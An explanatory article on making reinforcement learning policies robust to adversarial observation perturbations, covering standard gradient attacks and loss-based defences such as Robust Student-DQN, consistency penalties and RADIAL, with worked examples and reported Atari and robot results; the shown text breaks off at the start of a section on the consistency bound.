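# Making reinforcement learning policies robust to adversarial perturbations during supervised and offline training

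## What are the supervised stages of reinforcement learning, and where does an attack enter?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns to make a sequence of decisions by acting in an environment and collecting numerical rewards. The agent's decision rule is now usually a neural network, and neural networks are known to be sensitive to small, well-chosen changes in their input, which can change the output a great deal. Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) showed in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* that agents trained to play Atari video games have this weakness. In many cases, changing each pixel by at most 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, cut the agent's score by half or more. A change that small is lost when the image is stored in an ordinary 8-bit format.

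The usual defense is to have an adversary disturb the agent as it acts during training. But much of an agent's training involves fitting a network to stored inputs, much like ordinary supervised learning, in which a network learns from examples with known answers. Perhaps the defense could be added at that stage, without disturbing the agent as it collects data.

### States, rewards, policies and critics

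For example, a car might have to stay in the middle of its lane. Its state is its true position and sideways speed: *x* metres to the right of the lane's centre line, and *v* metres per second to the right. The action is a turn of the steering wheel. After each action, the environment moves to a new state and gives a reward, such as 1 − *x*², which is highest in the middle of the lane.

A policy, written π, is the rule that turns what the agent observes into an action or a probability for each action. Suppose the car's policy computes the score *g* = 0.5*x* + *v* and steers left by that amount, or right if the score is negative. In the state (0.30, −0.05), the car is 30 centimetres too far right and drifting slowly back. The score is 0.15 − 0.05 = 0.10, so the car steers slightly left.

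The agent's goal is the largest expected sum of rewards over time, with later rewards discounted:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99 a reward 100 steps away counts for about 0.37 of the same reward now. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, a survey of the field, give the two standard quantities that follow from this. The value *V*(*s*) is the discounted sum that the agent can expect from state *s* onward under its policy. The Q-value *Q*(*s*, *a*) is the same sum if the agent first takes action *a* and follows its policy after that. Q-values obey a recursion, which most training methods exploit:

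$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a')\right]$$

Here *s*′ is the next state and *a*′ is the action the policy takes there. A critic is a network that estimates *Q*. Some agents have a separate policy network, the actor, which learns from the critic's estimates. Others, such as the deep Q-network (DQN), the best-known method for Atari games, have no actor. DQN computes a Q-value for every available action and picks the action with the highest value.

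### Who collects the data

The behaviour policy is the policy whose actions produced the training data. Some methods train this same policy, while others train a different one.

An on-policy method learns only from the current policy's recent actions. TRPO, one of the three algorithms that Huang and colleagues attacked, is on-policy. It runs the current policy for whole episodes, updates the network from those episodes and then gathers new ones. An off-policy method can also learn from other policies' actions. DQN does this by storing each transition (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and drawing its training batches from the buffer at random. *Online Robustness Training for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Fischer, Stalder and colleagues, 2019) used a buffer of 200,000 transitions and batches of 32 in its Atari experiments. One batch therefore mixes actions chosen by many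 older versions of the network with random exploratory moves.

Offline reinforcement learning relies entirely on a fixed dataset, and the learner never interacts with the environment. For the car, the behaviour policy that collected the data might be a group of human drivers or an old controller, and the learner may not know which.

### The stages that resemble supervised learning

In five common stages of training, the trainer fits a network to stored inputs. All of them come close to one pattern:

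$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\,\ell\big(f_\theta(s),\,y(s)\big)\right]$$

*D* is the store of recorded inputs, *f* is the network with weights θ, *y*(*s*) is the target, and the loss ℓ measures how far the output is from the target. The stages differ in where *y* comes from.

In behaviour cloning, the training data comes from a demonstrator. It consists of pairs of observations and actions, such as what a human driver saw and how far they turned the wheel. The network learns to predict the action from the observation, without using rewards.

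In policy distillation, the target comes from another network, the teacher. Fischer and colleagues describe the classic procedure, which trains a DQN as the teacher in the usual way, records the states it encounters while playing new games, and then trains a student network to make the teacher's choices in those states. The original motive was mostly to get a smaller network that plays as well as the teacher.

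Actor and critic updates on a replay buffer are a looser fit. For the critic, the loss is a squared error averaged over the buffer, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write as

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,r,s')\sim D}\left[\big(y-Q(s,a;\theta)\big)^2\right]$$

In DQN, the target is *y* = *r* + γ max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′), where the maximum is over the next actions and the Q-values come from a lagging copy of the same network. The target therefore changes during training, unlike an ordinary supervised label. The actor's update uses no label. It changes the policy to increase the critic's estimate *Q*(*s*, π(*s*)) at the stored states.

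Offline reinforcement learning performs the same kinds of updates using a fixed dataset. It usually also discourages actions that are not in the dataset, because the critic's estimates for those actions are unreliable.

The last stage, supervised fine-tuning, applies to language models. The model is a policy whose observation is the text so far and whose action is the next token (a word or piece of a word). The trainer shows it example answers and raises the probability of each next token in them, which is mathematically the same as behaviour cloning.

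### The adversary changes the observation and nothing else

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) defined the state-adversarial Markov decision process, the formal setting that most later work uses. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a reward function *R*, transition probabilities *p* and a discount factor. The state-adversarial version adds a set *B*(*s*) for each state *s*, containing the observations an adversary may show the agent instead of *s*. The adversary ν picks one of these and the agent acts on it, but the environment's next state depends on the true state *s* and the agent's action.

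GPS is the standard illustration. An error in the reading does not move the car, but the car may steer by the reading and end up somewhere else. The value of a policy under attack shows where the damage gets in:

$$V(s)=\sum_a \pi\big(a\mid \nu(s)\big)\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V(s')\right]$$

The false observation ν(*s*) occurs once, inside the policy. Rewards and transitions depend on *s* and on the action that the agent took.

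The set *B*(*s*) is usually a box around the true state, meaning the adversary may change each coordinate by at most ε, the perturbation budget. (Papers on DQN also use ε for the share of random exploratory moves, which is unrelated.) Huang and colleagues also tried a different shape, which limits the total change over all pixels. In the game Pong, the best use of that budget was to draw a fake ball below the real one.

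Here the adversary chooses the observation error to suit the policy it is attacking, whereas in the older partially observable decision process, observation noise follows fixed probabilities. This makes the problem harder. Zhang and colleagues found that an optimal policy of the usual kind, which responds to an observation the same way at every time step, does not always exist. They gave no algorithm that solves the problem exactly, and practical methods do not solve it exactly either.

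### How an attacker finds the perturbation

The cheapest standard attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced for image classifiers. It takes the gradient of a loss *J* with respect to the input, keeps only the sign of each coordinate, and moves every coordinate by the full budget:

$$\hat{s} = s + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_s J(\theta,s,y)\big)$$

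A policy comes with no true label, so Huang and colleagues used the agent's own preferred action as *y*, assuming that the agent plays well. *J* is then the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the policy gives to that action. DQN always takes the action with the highest Q-value, so a tiny change in the input almost never changes the action, and the gradient is zero nearly everywhere. Huang and colleagues therefore turned the Q-values into probabilities, but only for the attack.

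One step on the car illustrates the whole mechanism. Suppose the car can choose only left or right, and chooses left with probability 1/(1 + e^(−*g*)).

- The true state is (0.30, −0.05) and the score is 0.10, so the probability of left is 0.525 and the car steers left.
- The gradient of *J* with respect to the two numbers is −0.475 × (0.5, 1.0), or about (−0.24, −0.48). Both signs are negative.
- With ε = 0.1, the adversary subtracts 0.1 from each number, and the car sees (0.20, −0.15).
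- The score is now 0.10 − 0.15 = −0.05, the probability of left drops to 0.488, and the car steers right, away from the centre line.

The score moved by 0.15, which is ε times the sum of the absolute weights (0.5 + 1.0). This sum tends to grow with the number of inputs, which explains a lot of the trouble with images. The Atari networks take in four frames of 84 × 84 pixels, or 28,224 numbers. If a network behaved like a linear function with weights of average size 0.01, a budget of 0.001 would move its output by 0.28. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy attributed adversarial examples to this near-linear behaviour, and the success of such a crude attack is decent evidence for their view.

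Real networks do bend, though, and a single step can miss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes several smaller steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

$$\hat{s}^{\,j+1}=\mathrm{Proj}_{B(s)}\left[\hat{s}^{\,j}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla J(\theta,\hat{s}^{\,j},y)\big)\right]$$

The projection pulls the result back into the box whenever a step leaves it. In the experiments of Fischer and colleagues, four such steps with a budget of 0.004, about one brightness level out of 255, cut the average score of ordinary DQN agents from 33 to 0 in Freeway, from about 9,400 to 0 in Road Runner, and from 20.2 to −20.7 in Pong, where the worst possible score is −21.

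FGSM and PGD are ways of searching, and the attacker can put different objectives into them. Zhang and colleagues describe an attack that looks for the largest change in the agent's behaviour:

$$\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)$$

D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how different two probability distributions are. It reaches its minimum, zero, when they are identical, so its gradient at the unperturbed state is also zero. An attack that started there would never move, so the search has to begin from a randomly shifted point.

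A large change in action need not be a harmful one. Go back to the car that steers left by the amount *g*. Within the same budget, the adversary can turn the clean action (0.10 to the left) into 0.25 to the left or 0.05 to the right. Both differ from it by 0.15, and the action-difference attack has no reason to prefer either. To tell them apart the attacker needs an estimate of consequences, and the critic supplies one:

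$$\min_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} Q\big(s,\pi(\hat{s})\big)$$

The true state *s* stays in the first slot because the action's consequences depend on where the car really is. The perturbed state belongs only inside the policy. Zhang and colleagues point out that an earlier version of this attack put the perturbed state in both slots, and they found the corrected form stronger. The attack's weakness is that it depends on the critic. If the critic is wrong about which actions are bad, the attacker gets a poor direction, and the agent can look more robust than it is.

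### Attacking the acting agent, or attacking the loss

During training, these perturbations can enter at two places.

The adversary can attack the agent while it acts. The car is at (0.30, −0.05), sees (0.20, −0.15) and steers right. At the next step, its true position is further right than it would have been without the attack, and that transition goes into the training data. The errors add up over an episode, so the attack changes which states the agent visits and the data it learns from.

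Or the trainer can leave the driving alone and apply the perturbation to stored observations when computing the loss:

$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{s\sim D}\left[\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} \ell\big(f_\theta(\hat{s}),\,y(s)\big)\right]$$

Suppose the log contains the observation (0.30, −0.05) with the action "left". The trainer feeds the network the perturbed observation (0.20, −0.15), keeps "left" as the correct action and updates the weights. With a learning rate of 1, the first update raises the score at the perturbed point from −0.05 to −0.02, and the second raises it to +0.01. The worst perturbation within the budget then no longer changes the network's choice in that state. No driving takes place during these updates, and the log does not change.

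With a replay buffer, the perturbed loss indirectly affects later data if the network with the altered weights also drives the car afterwards. The loss has no effect on data collection when the dataset is fixed or when a different policy collects the data.

Two other things have similar names. In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data or the rewards so that the agent learns the wrong thing, whereas here the trainer adds the perturbations on purpose and the recorded data remain uncorrupted. Some offline methods also train a critic or a model of the environment "adversarially", but only to keep its estimates pessimistic about actions that the data do not cover. This alone does not protect against a false observation.

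One advantage of putting the attack in the loss is that it needs no extra environment steps, only extra computation, roughly one more forward and backward pass through the network for each attack step. In *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness*, Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues (2025) estimate that training an agent and a learned adversary in turns effectively doubles the number of environment steps. They add that such schemes have been limited to on-policy methods, because the adversary learns from the behaviour of a fixed agent, while an off-policy agent keeps changing.

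Feeding false readings to a car on a real road to train it is also dangerous. As Schott and colleagues note, agents usually train in simulation, where a crash does no harm, so the danger matters most when the data come from physical machines or from people.

The third reason is that attacks on an acting agent can stop it from learning at all. Fischer and colleagues report that earlier work found this, especially for agents with high-dimensional inputs such as game frames. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. An agent trained normally with PPO, a common on-policy algorithm, scored about 3,168. An agent attacked on half of its training steps scored 174, and one attacked on every step scored 6. An agent that keeps falling over presumably never gets the experience it needs to learn to hop.

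Despite that result, attacking an agent while it acts can still work. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) proposed training the agent and its adversary in turns, with the adversary also a learned agent, and this produced robust policies. Adding perturbations in the loss is not always safe either. Fischer and colleagues warn that adversarial training applied directly to a Q-network severely hurts its performance, so they perturbed only the inputs of a student network that learned to copy it.

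## Can a policy be made robust in the network update alone?

Fischer and colleagues' method, Robust Student-DQN, splits the agent into two networks. The first, *Q*, learns action values in the ordinary way and receives only clean states. The second, the student *S*, learns to choose the action that *Q* ranks highest, even when *S*'s input is perturbed.

### A robust student next to an ordinary Q-network

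In classic policy distillation, the teacher finishes training before the student starts. Here both learn at the same time, and the algorithm repeats five steps:

1. The student observes the game and picks an action, with some random exploration.
2. The transition goes into the replay buffer.
3. *Q* takes an ordinary DQN step on a batch of clean transitions from the buffer.
4. The trainer attacks the student on stored states. For each state *s*, PGD looks for a nearby *ŝ* at which the student is less likely to choose the action it currently prefers.
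5. The student takes a gradient step towards choosing, at *ŝ*, the action that *Q* ranks highest at *s*.

The loss in the last step is a cross-entropy:

$$L(\theta_S) = -\log\,\sigma\big(S(\hat{s};\theta_S)\big)_{a^*},\qquad a^*=\arg\max_a Q(s,a)$$

The softmax function σ turns the student's outputs into probabilities. The trainer treats *ŝ* as a constant, so the gradient does not flow back through the attack. In practice, both networks use the "dueling" design, which computes one value for the state and a separate advantage for each action. The state value is the same for every action, so only the advantages determine which action the agent takes. The student also learns the state value using a squared-error loss because this helps training.

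During training, the student plays the games without being attacked, and its experience fills the replay buffer. The behaviour policy is therefore the network that the perturbed loss has changed. Fischer and colleagues rely on the standard result that Q-learning converges to the correct values whichever policy explores, provided the exploration is random enough. A deep network trained for a few million frames is some way from meeting the conditions of that theorem. As a precaution, they multiplied the variance of the student's exploration noise by four, because the student lags behind *Q* and may need more varied experience. The experiment does not test how a robust student would do on data collected by a fragile DQN.

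The agents trained on five Atari games for 4 million frames each. The training attack took one gradient step and the test attack took four, both with a budget of about one brightness level.

| Game | DQN, no attack | DQN, attacked | Robust student, no attack | Robust student, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 33.0 | 0.0 | 29.3 | 27.9 |
| Bank Heist | 222 | 3.3 | 113 | 121 |
| Pong | 20.2 | −20.7 | 16.7 | 15.9 |
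| Boxing | 95.9 | −2.8 | 93.3 | 70.3 |
| Road Runner | 9,407 | 0 | 11,920 | 9,293 |

The student was trained against a one-step attack, but it also resisted longer searches. Against a 50-step attack, it still scored 28.1 in Freeway, 16.8 in Pong and 7,660 in Road Runner.

The loss in clean score is harder to judge. Each average comes from 15 episodes played with one saved set of weights, and scores in some games vary widely. In Bank Heist, the standard deviations are 239 for DQN and 165 for the student, so the apparent fall from 222 to 113 is about one and a half standard errors. Fischer and colleagues explain that in Bank Heist and Road Runner an agent often does well on the first level and scores almost nothing on the next. For both kinds of agent, they also saved the weights that scored highest in a validation episode during training, which makes both look better than their final weights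 would. The attack's effect in Freeway and Pong is far too large for these problems to change the conclusion there.

### From surviving an attack to a proof

A harmful perturbation may exist even if PGD finds none. Interval propagation can prove that none exists. It replaces each input with the range of values the adversary could give it, then computes, layer by layer, a range that must contain each output.

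With the car at (0.30, −0.05) and ε = 0.1, the position reading lies between 0.20 and 0.40 and the speed reading between −0.15 and 0.05, so the score 0.5*x* + *v* lies between −0.05 and 0.25. Because that range includes negative scores, there is no proof that the car steers left. With ε = 0.05, the range is 0.025 to 0.175, and every allowed reading makes the car steer left. The certified radius, which is the largest ε with a proof at this state, is 0.10/1.5, or about 0.067.

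The car's policy is linear, so these ranges are exact. In a deep network they are usually much too wide, because the calculation treats neurons as independent when they depend on the same input. If two neurons both equal *x*, and *x* lies between 0.2 and 0.4, their difference is always zero, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −0.2 to 0.2. These errors accumulate over the layers, and an ordinary DQN has a certified radius of practically zero. The radius is that small partly because the network is fragile and partly because the calculated ranges are too wide.

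Certified training deals with both by putting the ranges into the loss. For the student's advantages *A*, Fischer and colleagues used

$$L = \big(V_Q(s)-V_S(s)\big)^2+\lambda\,H\big(A_S(s),a^*\big)+(1-\lambda)\,L_I\big(A_S(B(s)),a^*\big)$$

Here *H* is the ordinary cross-entropy on the clean state, and *L_I* is a loss computed on the output ranges for the whole box *B*(*s*). Between frame 500,000 and frame 4 million, they moved λ from 1 to 0 and widened the box from nothing to one brightness level, so the agent learned to play before it learned to be provably robust.

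The average certified radius was 2.0 brightness levels in Freeway, 1.4 in Bank Heist and Boxing, 1.2 in Road Runner and 1.1 in Pong. Scores fell only slightly in Freeway (33.0 to 32.5) and Boxing (95.9 to 90.5), but much more in Road Runner (9,407 to 5,167) and Pong (20.2 to 5.1).

The Pong figure is weaker evidence against certification than it looks, because its standard deviation is 14 and the comparison is not quite fair. The certified agents had to be evaluated with their final weights, since the robustness term reaches full strength only at the end of training, while the DQN was evaluated at its best snapshot. Certification also need not lower the score in Pong. *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang et al., 2020) reports a different training method that scored a perfect 21.0 with every action certified against changes of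 one brightness level.

A certificate covers only one state. If every action in a game is certified, the attack cannot change that game. If some states lack certificates, a full check has to follow every action the adversary might trigger. With 20 such states and two possible actions in each, that means about a million games. Even full certification holds only for the tested starting conditions. For this reason, Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues (2020) avoid the usual term "certified defense" in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss*. They find it misleading because the method certifies nothing about unseen data.

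A proposed faster check needs one game instead of a million. At each step, it uses the output ranges to list the actions that an allowed perturbation might trigger, then takes the one the policy rates lowest. This choice is greedy, so the action that looks worst at one step may not do the most damage over the whole game.

### One network with a consistency penalty

The second network turns out to be optional. Zhang and colleagues train a single policy with two loss terms:

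$$L(\theta)=L_{\text{RL}}(\theta)+\kappa\sum_{s}\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)} D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid s),\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid\hat{s})\big)$$

*L*_RL is the usual reinforcement learning loss on clean data. The second term is a consistency regulariser, which penalises the policy for acting differently on a state and on its worst perturbed version. This penalty is used because the reward lost under attack is at most a constant times the largest such change in behaviour. The agent plays without an adversary, and the trainer searches for *ŝ* only when updating the network.

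The measure of difference *D* depends on the algorithm. For DQN it is a hinge loss on the ranking of the actions:

$$\max\Big\{\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\;\max_{a\neq a^*}\;Q(\hat{s},a)-Q(\hat{s},a^*),\;-c\Big\}$$

Now *a*\* is the network's best action at the clean state. The inner expression is the amount by which some rival action overtakes *a*\* at the worst perturbed state. Once *a*\* leads every rival by the small margin *c* throughout the box, the penalty no longer affects the update.

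Fischer and colleagues warned against adversarial training directly on a Q-network, and the network here is also a Q-network. The difference is probably that the hinge term constrains only the order of the actions. The targets for the Q-values still come from clean states.

For PPO, whose policy is a bell curve around a mean action μ(*s*), the Kullback–Leibler divergence reduces to the squared shift of the mean, scaled by the policy's own spread Σ:

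$$\tfrac12\max_{\hat{s}\in B(s)}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\big(\mu(\hat{s})-\mu(s)\big)$$

For DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic method whose actor outputs a single action, the penalty is the distance between π(*s*) and π(*ŝ*) at states drawn from the replay buffer.

A policy that ignores the observation is perfectly consistent but useless. For the car that steers left by *g* = 0.5*x* + *v*, an adversary with ε = 0.1 can change the steering by at most 0.15. Halving both coefficients reduces that to 0.075, but it also reduces the clean steering from 0.10 to 0.05, so the car takes longer to get back to the middle of the lane. The weight κ controls this trade-off, and for PPO Zhang and colleagues tried six values from 0.003 to 1.0. Sometimes the adversary is so strong that an insensitive policy is better. In their three-state toy environment, the adversary can show the agent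 any state. The best ordinary policy earns 100 without an attack and 0 with one, while a policy that acts at random still earns something under attack.

As in the action-difference attack, the divergence has zero gradient at the clean state. Zhang and colleagues tried two ways to handle this. One adds random noise to the gradient steps. The other computes an upper bound on the maximum divergence using convex relaxation, a family of methods that usually bound a network's output more tightly than plain intervals do. In the PPO experiments, Zhang and colleagues also raised the budget gradually from zero over the first three quarters of training.

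For DQN, they compared the convex bound with an ordinary PGD search. Under a ten-step attack of one brightness level, both versions scored 21.0 in Pong, but the convex version scored higher in the other three games: 30.0 versus 23.7 in Freeway, 1,232 versus 1,006 in Bank Heist, and 44,732 versus 20,402 in Road Runner. The convex agents had a certificate for every action in Pong and Freeway, 98.4% of actions in Bank Heist, and 47.5% in Road Runner, while the PGD agents had none. Without an attack, the convex agent scored 30.0 in Freeway, down from 34.0 for plain DQN.

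The results on simulated robots are good but less complete. In Humanoid, a walking figure with 376 state variables, plain PPO scored 5,271 without an attack and 884 under the strongest of five attacks. With the penalty and the noisy search, the scores were 6,624 and 6,074. In Hopper, the penalty nearly doubled the score under the strongest attack, from about 734 to 1,403, but this was still 60% below the robust agent's clean score of 3,523. Zhang and colleagues trained each kind of PPO agent at least 15 times, and most regularised agents held up better than most ordinary ones, so the improvement did not depend on a single run. The replay-buffer version also worked. For DDPG on Ant, a four-legged robot, the score of the median agent from 11 runs rose from 142 to 2,007 under the strongest attack.

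The study's own attack did the most damage in Hopper. After training, the attacker runs the agent, fits a new critic to the resulting episodes and searches for observations that lead the agent to take the actions this critic rates worst. A penalty keeps the critic's ratings from changing sharply when the action changes slightly, so that its gradients are useful for this search. The regularised Hopper agent scored 1,403 against this attack and 2,997 against the attack that only looks for the largest change in action.

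That gap matters for reading a similar paper from the same month. Shen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Robust and Smooth Policy*, wanted above all to make learning faster. Physical environments mostly change smoothly, they argued, so good policies should be smooth too, and a penalty on jumpy policies shrinks the space that the algorithm has to search. Their penalty for TRPO is a symmetrical version of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the states that the current policy visits. For DDPG they average over the states of the behaviour policy, and penalise either the actor or the critic. The critic's version is

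$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\beta}\;\max_{\tilde{s}\in B(s)}\big(Q(s,a)-Q(\tilde{s},a)\big)^2$$

where β is the behaviour policy. The deployed agent never consults its critic, so this penalty can only help indirectly, by shaping what the actor learns.

Over ten initialisations per task, the smoothed agents mostly reached higher rewards, with less variation between runs. The robustness test covered two tasks, Swimmer and HalfCheetah, and the smoothed agents' rewards fell more slowly as the disturbance grew. But the adversarial test used the largest-change attack, which is the same search used to compute the training penalty. The Hopper results suggest that a stronger attack might have lowered rewards much further.

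### Penalising only the mistakes that matter

A consistency penalty treats every change of action alike. If two actions are about equally good, switching between them is harmless, and a loss that forbids it wastes some of the network's capacity. Oikarinen and colleagues built this into their method, RADIAL, which mixes the ordinary loss with an adversarial one:

$$L=\kappa L_{\text{nom}}+(1-\kappa)L_{\text{adv}}$$

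For DQN, the adversarial loss uses interval propagation to get a lower bound and an upper bound on each Q-value over the box. It then adds up the overlaps between the range of the action *a* that the agent took and the range of each alternative *y*:

$$L_{\text{adv}}=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y d_y\cdot\max\big(0,\;\overline{Q}(s,y)-\underline{Q}(s,a)+\tfrac12 d_y\big)\Big],\qquad d_y=\max\big(0,\,Q(s,a)-Q(s,y)\big)$$

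The weight *d_y* is the clean difference in value between the two actions, and half of it also serves as a safety margin. Suppose *a* has a Q-value of 1.0 and the adversary can raise or lower any Q-value by 0.3.

- An alternative worth 0.9 can reach 1.2, while *a* can fall to 0.7. The ranges overlap by 0.5, the margin adds 0.05, and the weight is 0.1. The penalty is 0.055.
- An alternative worth 0.2 can reach only 0.5, so the ranges do not overlap at all. The margin of 0.4 still leaves a shortfall of 0.2, and the weight is 0.8. The penalty is 0.16.

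The penalty for the bad alternative is three times as large as for the nearly equal one, although no allowed perturbation can make the policy choose the bad one yet. The hinge loss of Zhang and colleagues would instead penalize the 0.9 action and, with a small margin, ignore the 0.2 action.

The action *a* in this loss is the one recorded in the transition, and the replay buffer includes random exploratory moves. When the recorded move is poor, *d_y* is zero for every better action, so the loss keeps only the even worse actions below it.

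The overlap idea does not carry over to continuous actions. For PPO, Oikarinen and colleagues instead minimise an upper bound on the loss under attack. PPO makes actions that turned out better than expected more likely and worse ones less likely. The robust version uses the lowest probability that any allowed perturbation could give to a good action, and the highest it could give to a bad one. They apply these bounds only to the policy under training. They leave the previous policy's probabilities unchanged because it gathered the experience without perturbations.

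"Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss" reports that RADIAL agents beat both Robust Student-DQN and the agents of Zhang and colleagues under attack, withstand perturbations up to five times larger, and need between a tenth and a half of the computation of Zhang and colleagues' method. In ProcGen, a set of games with randomly generated levels, the agents kept high rewards on levels they had never seen, even with changes of five brightness levels per pixel. The protection therefore extended beyond the recorded states, at least to new levels from the same generator.

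### Distillation without adversarial examples

In all these methods, the network being made robust also plays the games it learns from. Qu, Ong and colleagues (2020), in *Adversary Agnostic Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning*, separated playing from learning completely. They trained an ordinary teacher for each of the same five Atari games, recorded 100,000 states with the teacher's outputs, and trained a student on 90% of them. The student did not play during training, and the researchers computed no adversarial examples.

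Their argument starts from the gap *G*(*s*) between the student's probability for the teacher's action and its probability for a rival. An attack succeeds when it makes the gap negative. For a small perturbation δ,

$$G(s+\delta)\approx G(s)+\delta\cdot\nabla_s G(s)$$

The attacker controls only δ, so the trainer should widen the gap and shrink its gradient. If each component of δ is limited to between −ε and ε, the worst δ lowers the gap by ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's components, just as it lowered the car's score.

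The loss has one term for each aim:

$$L_{\text{gap}}=-\,\pi(a^T\mid s)^{\eta}\;H_{\text{rest}}(s),\qquad L=L_{\text{gap}}+\beta\,\Big\|\frac{\partial L_{\text{gap}}}{\partial s}\Big\|$$

Here *a^T* is the teacher's action and *H*_rest is the entropy of the other actions' probabilities after they are rescaled to add up to one. Entropy is highest when the probabilities are equal, so the loss rewards the student for spreading its remaining probability evenly. For example, if there are four actions and the student puts 0.6 on the teacher's action and 0.4 on one other, the gap between the top two probabilities is 0.2. If it splits the 0.4 evenly among the other three actions, each gets about 0.13 and the gap is 0.47. The formula needs at least three actions, because with two there is only one other action, so the entropy and the loss are always zero.

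The students look much more robust to PGD than their teachers, whose scores fell to about zero in Freeway and Road Runner and to −21 in Pong. Against a ten-step attack with a budget of one brightness level, the students scored 34.0 in Freeway, 21.0 in Pong, 1,621 in Bank Heist and 32,076 in Road Runner, all as good as their clean scores. With three times the budget and 50 steps, their Pong score fell to 17.1 and their other scores barely changed. Training was also quick, averaging 18 seconds per pass over the data, against 41 seconds for adversarial training with ten-step PGD and 68 seconds with twenty-step PGD.

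The student played badly when the gradient term had too much weight. With β = 100 it lost every point in Pong, and with β of 10 or more it scored almost nothing in Bank Heist. Too large a consistency penalty causes the same failure, because the policy becomes too insensitive to its input to play well.

If the scores are right, this is the clearest evidence that fragile agents can collect data good enough to train a robust one. The theory calls for more caution. Qu and colleagues present their theorems as guarantees, but the derivation drops everything beyond the first-order term. This assumes that the network is effectively linear inside the box of allowed perturbations, and multi-step attacks exist because networks are not linear there.

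The second, more serious reason concerns how defensive distillation failed. Papernot and colleagues proposed it in 2016 for image classifiers. It trains a student network to match a teacher network's probabilities, which are softened by dividing both networks' outputs by a large number, the temperature. At test time the division stops. Suppose the teacher's softened probabilities for two classes are 0.73 and 0.27 at a temperature of 100. To match them, the student needs outputs that differ by about 100. Without the division, its probability for the preferred class is 1 minus about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴, which ordinary computer arithmetic rounds to exactly 1. The cross-entropy gradient is then zero, so a gradient-based attack has no direction to follow.

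Defensive distillation does not remove the adversarial examples. An attacker can recover the gradient by dividing the outputs by the temperature again, then use it to find them. Carlini and Wagner broke the defence this way within the year, and Fischer and colleagues cite them when stressing that their own distillation step is not a defence by itself. The protection in their method, Robust Student-DQN, comes from the perturbed inputs.

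A saturated network also has a wide probability gap and a small input gradient. Qu and colleagues tested their students with three attacks (PGD, FGSM and a third that changes the most influential pixels), all of which follow the student's own gradients, so a saturated student and a truly robust one could produce similar scores. They cite an analysis in which widening the gap reduces this problem, and the loss of three or four points in Pong shows that the gradients were of some use to the attacks. But they did not try the obvious checks, such as attacking the raw outputs before the softmax, or computing the perturbation on the teacher and showing it to the student. Until someone runs these checks, the perturbed-loss and interval methods have better evidence.

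### Ranking the methods, and what came after

The published comparisons between these methods are unreliable, partly because the starting agents differ. In Bank Heist, the ordinary DQN of Fischer and colleagues scored 222 after 4 million frames, and that of Zhang and colleagues scored 1,308 after 6 million. Zhang and colleagues report 1,232 under attack, against 191 for Robust Student-DQN, but most of this difference existed before either defence was added. In Freeway, where the baselines match, Robust Student-DQN scores higher, 32.5 to 30.0, although it faced a weaker attack.

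Those quoted figures also come from an experiment that doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. Zhang and colleagues took their comparison scores from a second set of agents, which Fischer and colleagues trained while an adversary altered their observations. The adversary changed each observation to strengthen the action the agent already preferred, so that training seemed to go well, and was then removed at test time. Without this adversary during training, the student's scores under attack were 27.9 instead of 32.5 in Freeway, 121 instead of 191 in Bank Heist, and 9,293 instead of 5,753 in Road Runner.

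Qu and colleagues also made copying errors. Their table gives Robust Student-DQN's score under attack in Bank Heist as 18.13, which is its score in Pong. The correct figure is 190.67, which raises the share of the clean score kept under attack from 7.6% to 80%. They also list plain DQN at 564 instead of 56.4, which makes the undefended agent look ten times as robust as it was.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Bootstrapped Opportunistic Curriculum* (2022) builds on RADIAL by adding a curriculum, meaning that training proceeds through a sequence of stages. For DQN, it uses RADIAL's overlap loss because this did better in practice than the strict upper bound. The overlap loss is looser and its theory is less clean, but it better reflects which mistakes matter.

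By 2025 the field had not settled on one approach. In their survey of work from 2021 to 2025, Wu and colleagues still list distillation among the current defences, alongside adversarial training, competitive training, robust learning and attack detection. They name generalisation and the amount of computation required among the main unsolved problems. Interval bounds have reduced the computation. Generalisation is harder for a defence built into the loss, because the trainer must fix the shape and size of the perturbation box in advance, and the penalty applies only around the states that the behaviour policy recorded.

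## What must hold for the behaviour policy and the states it records?

Training on perturbed copies of recorded states works only if those states resemble the ones the agent will reach under attack, and if the actions the network learns to preserve under perturbation are good actions for an agent under attack. The theorem behind consistency penalties is very weak because it takes a maximum over all states instead of specifying which ones matter.

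### The consistency bound

The theorem comes from *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*. It limits how much value a policy π can lose under the strongest attack:

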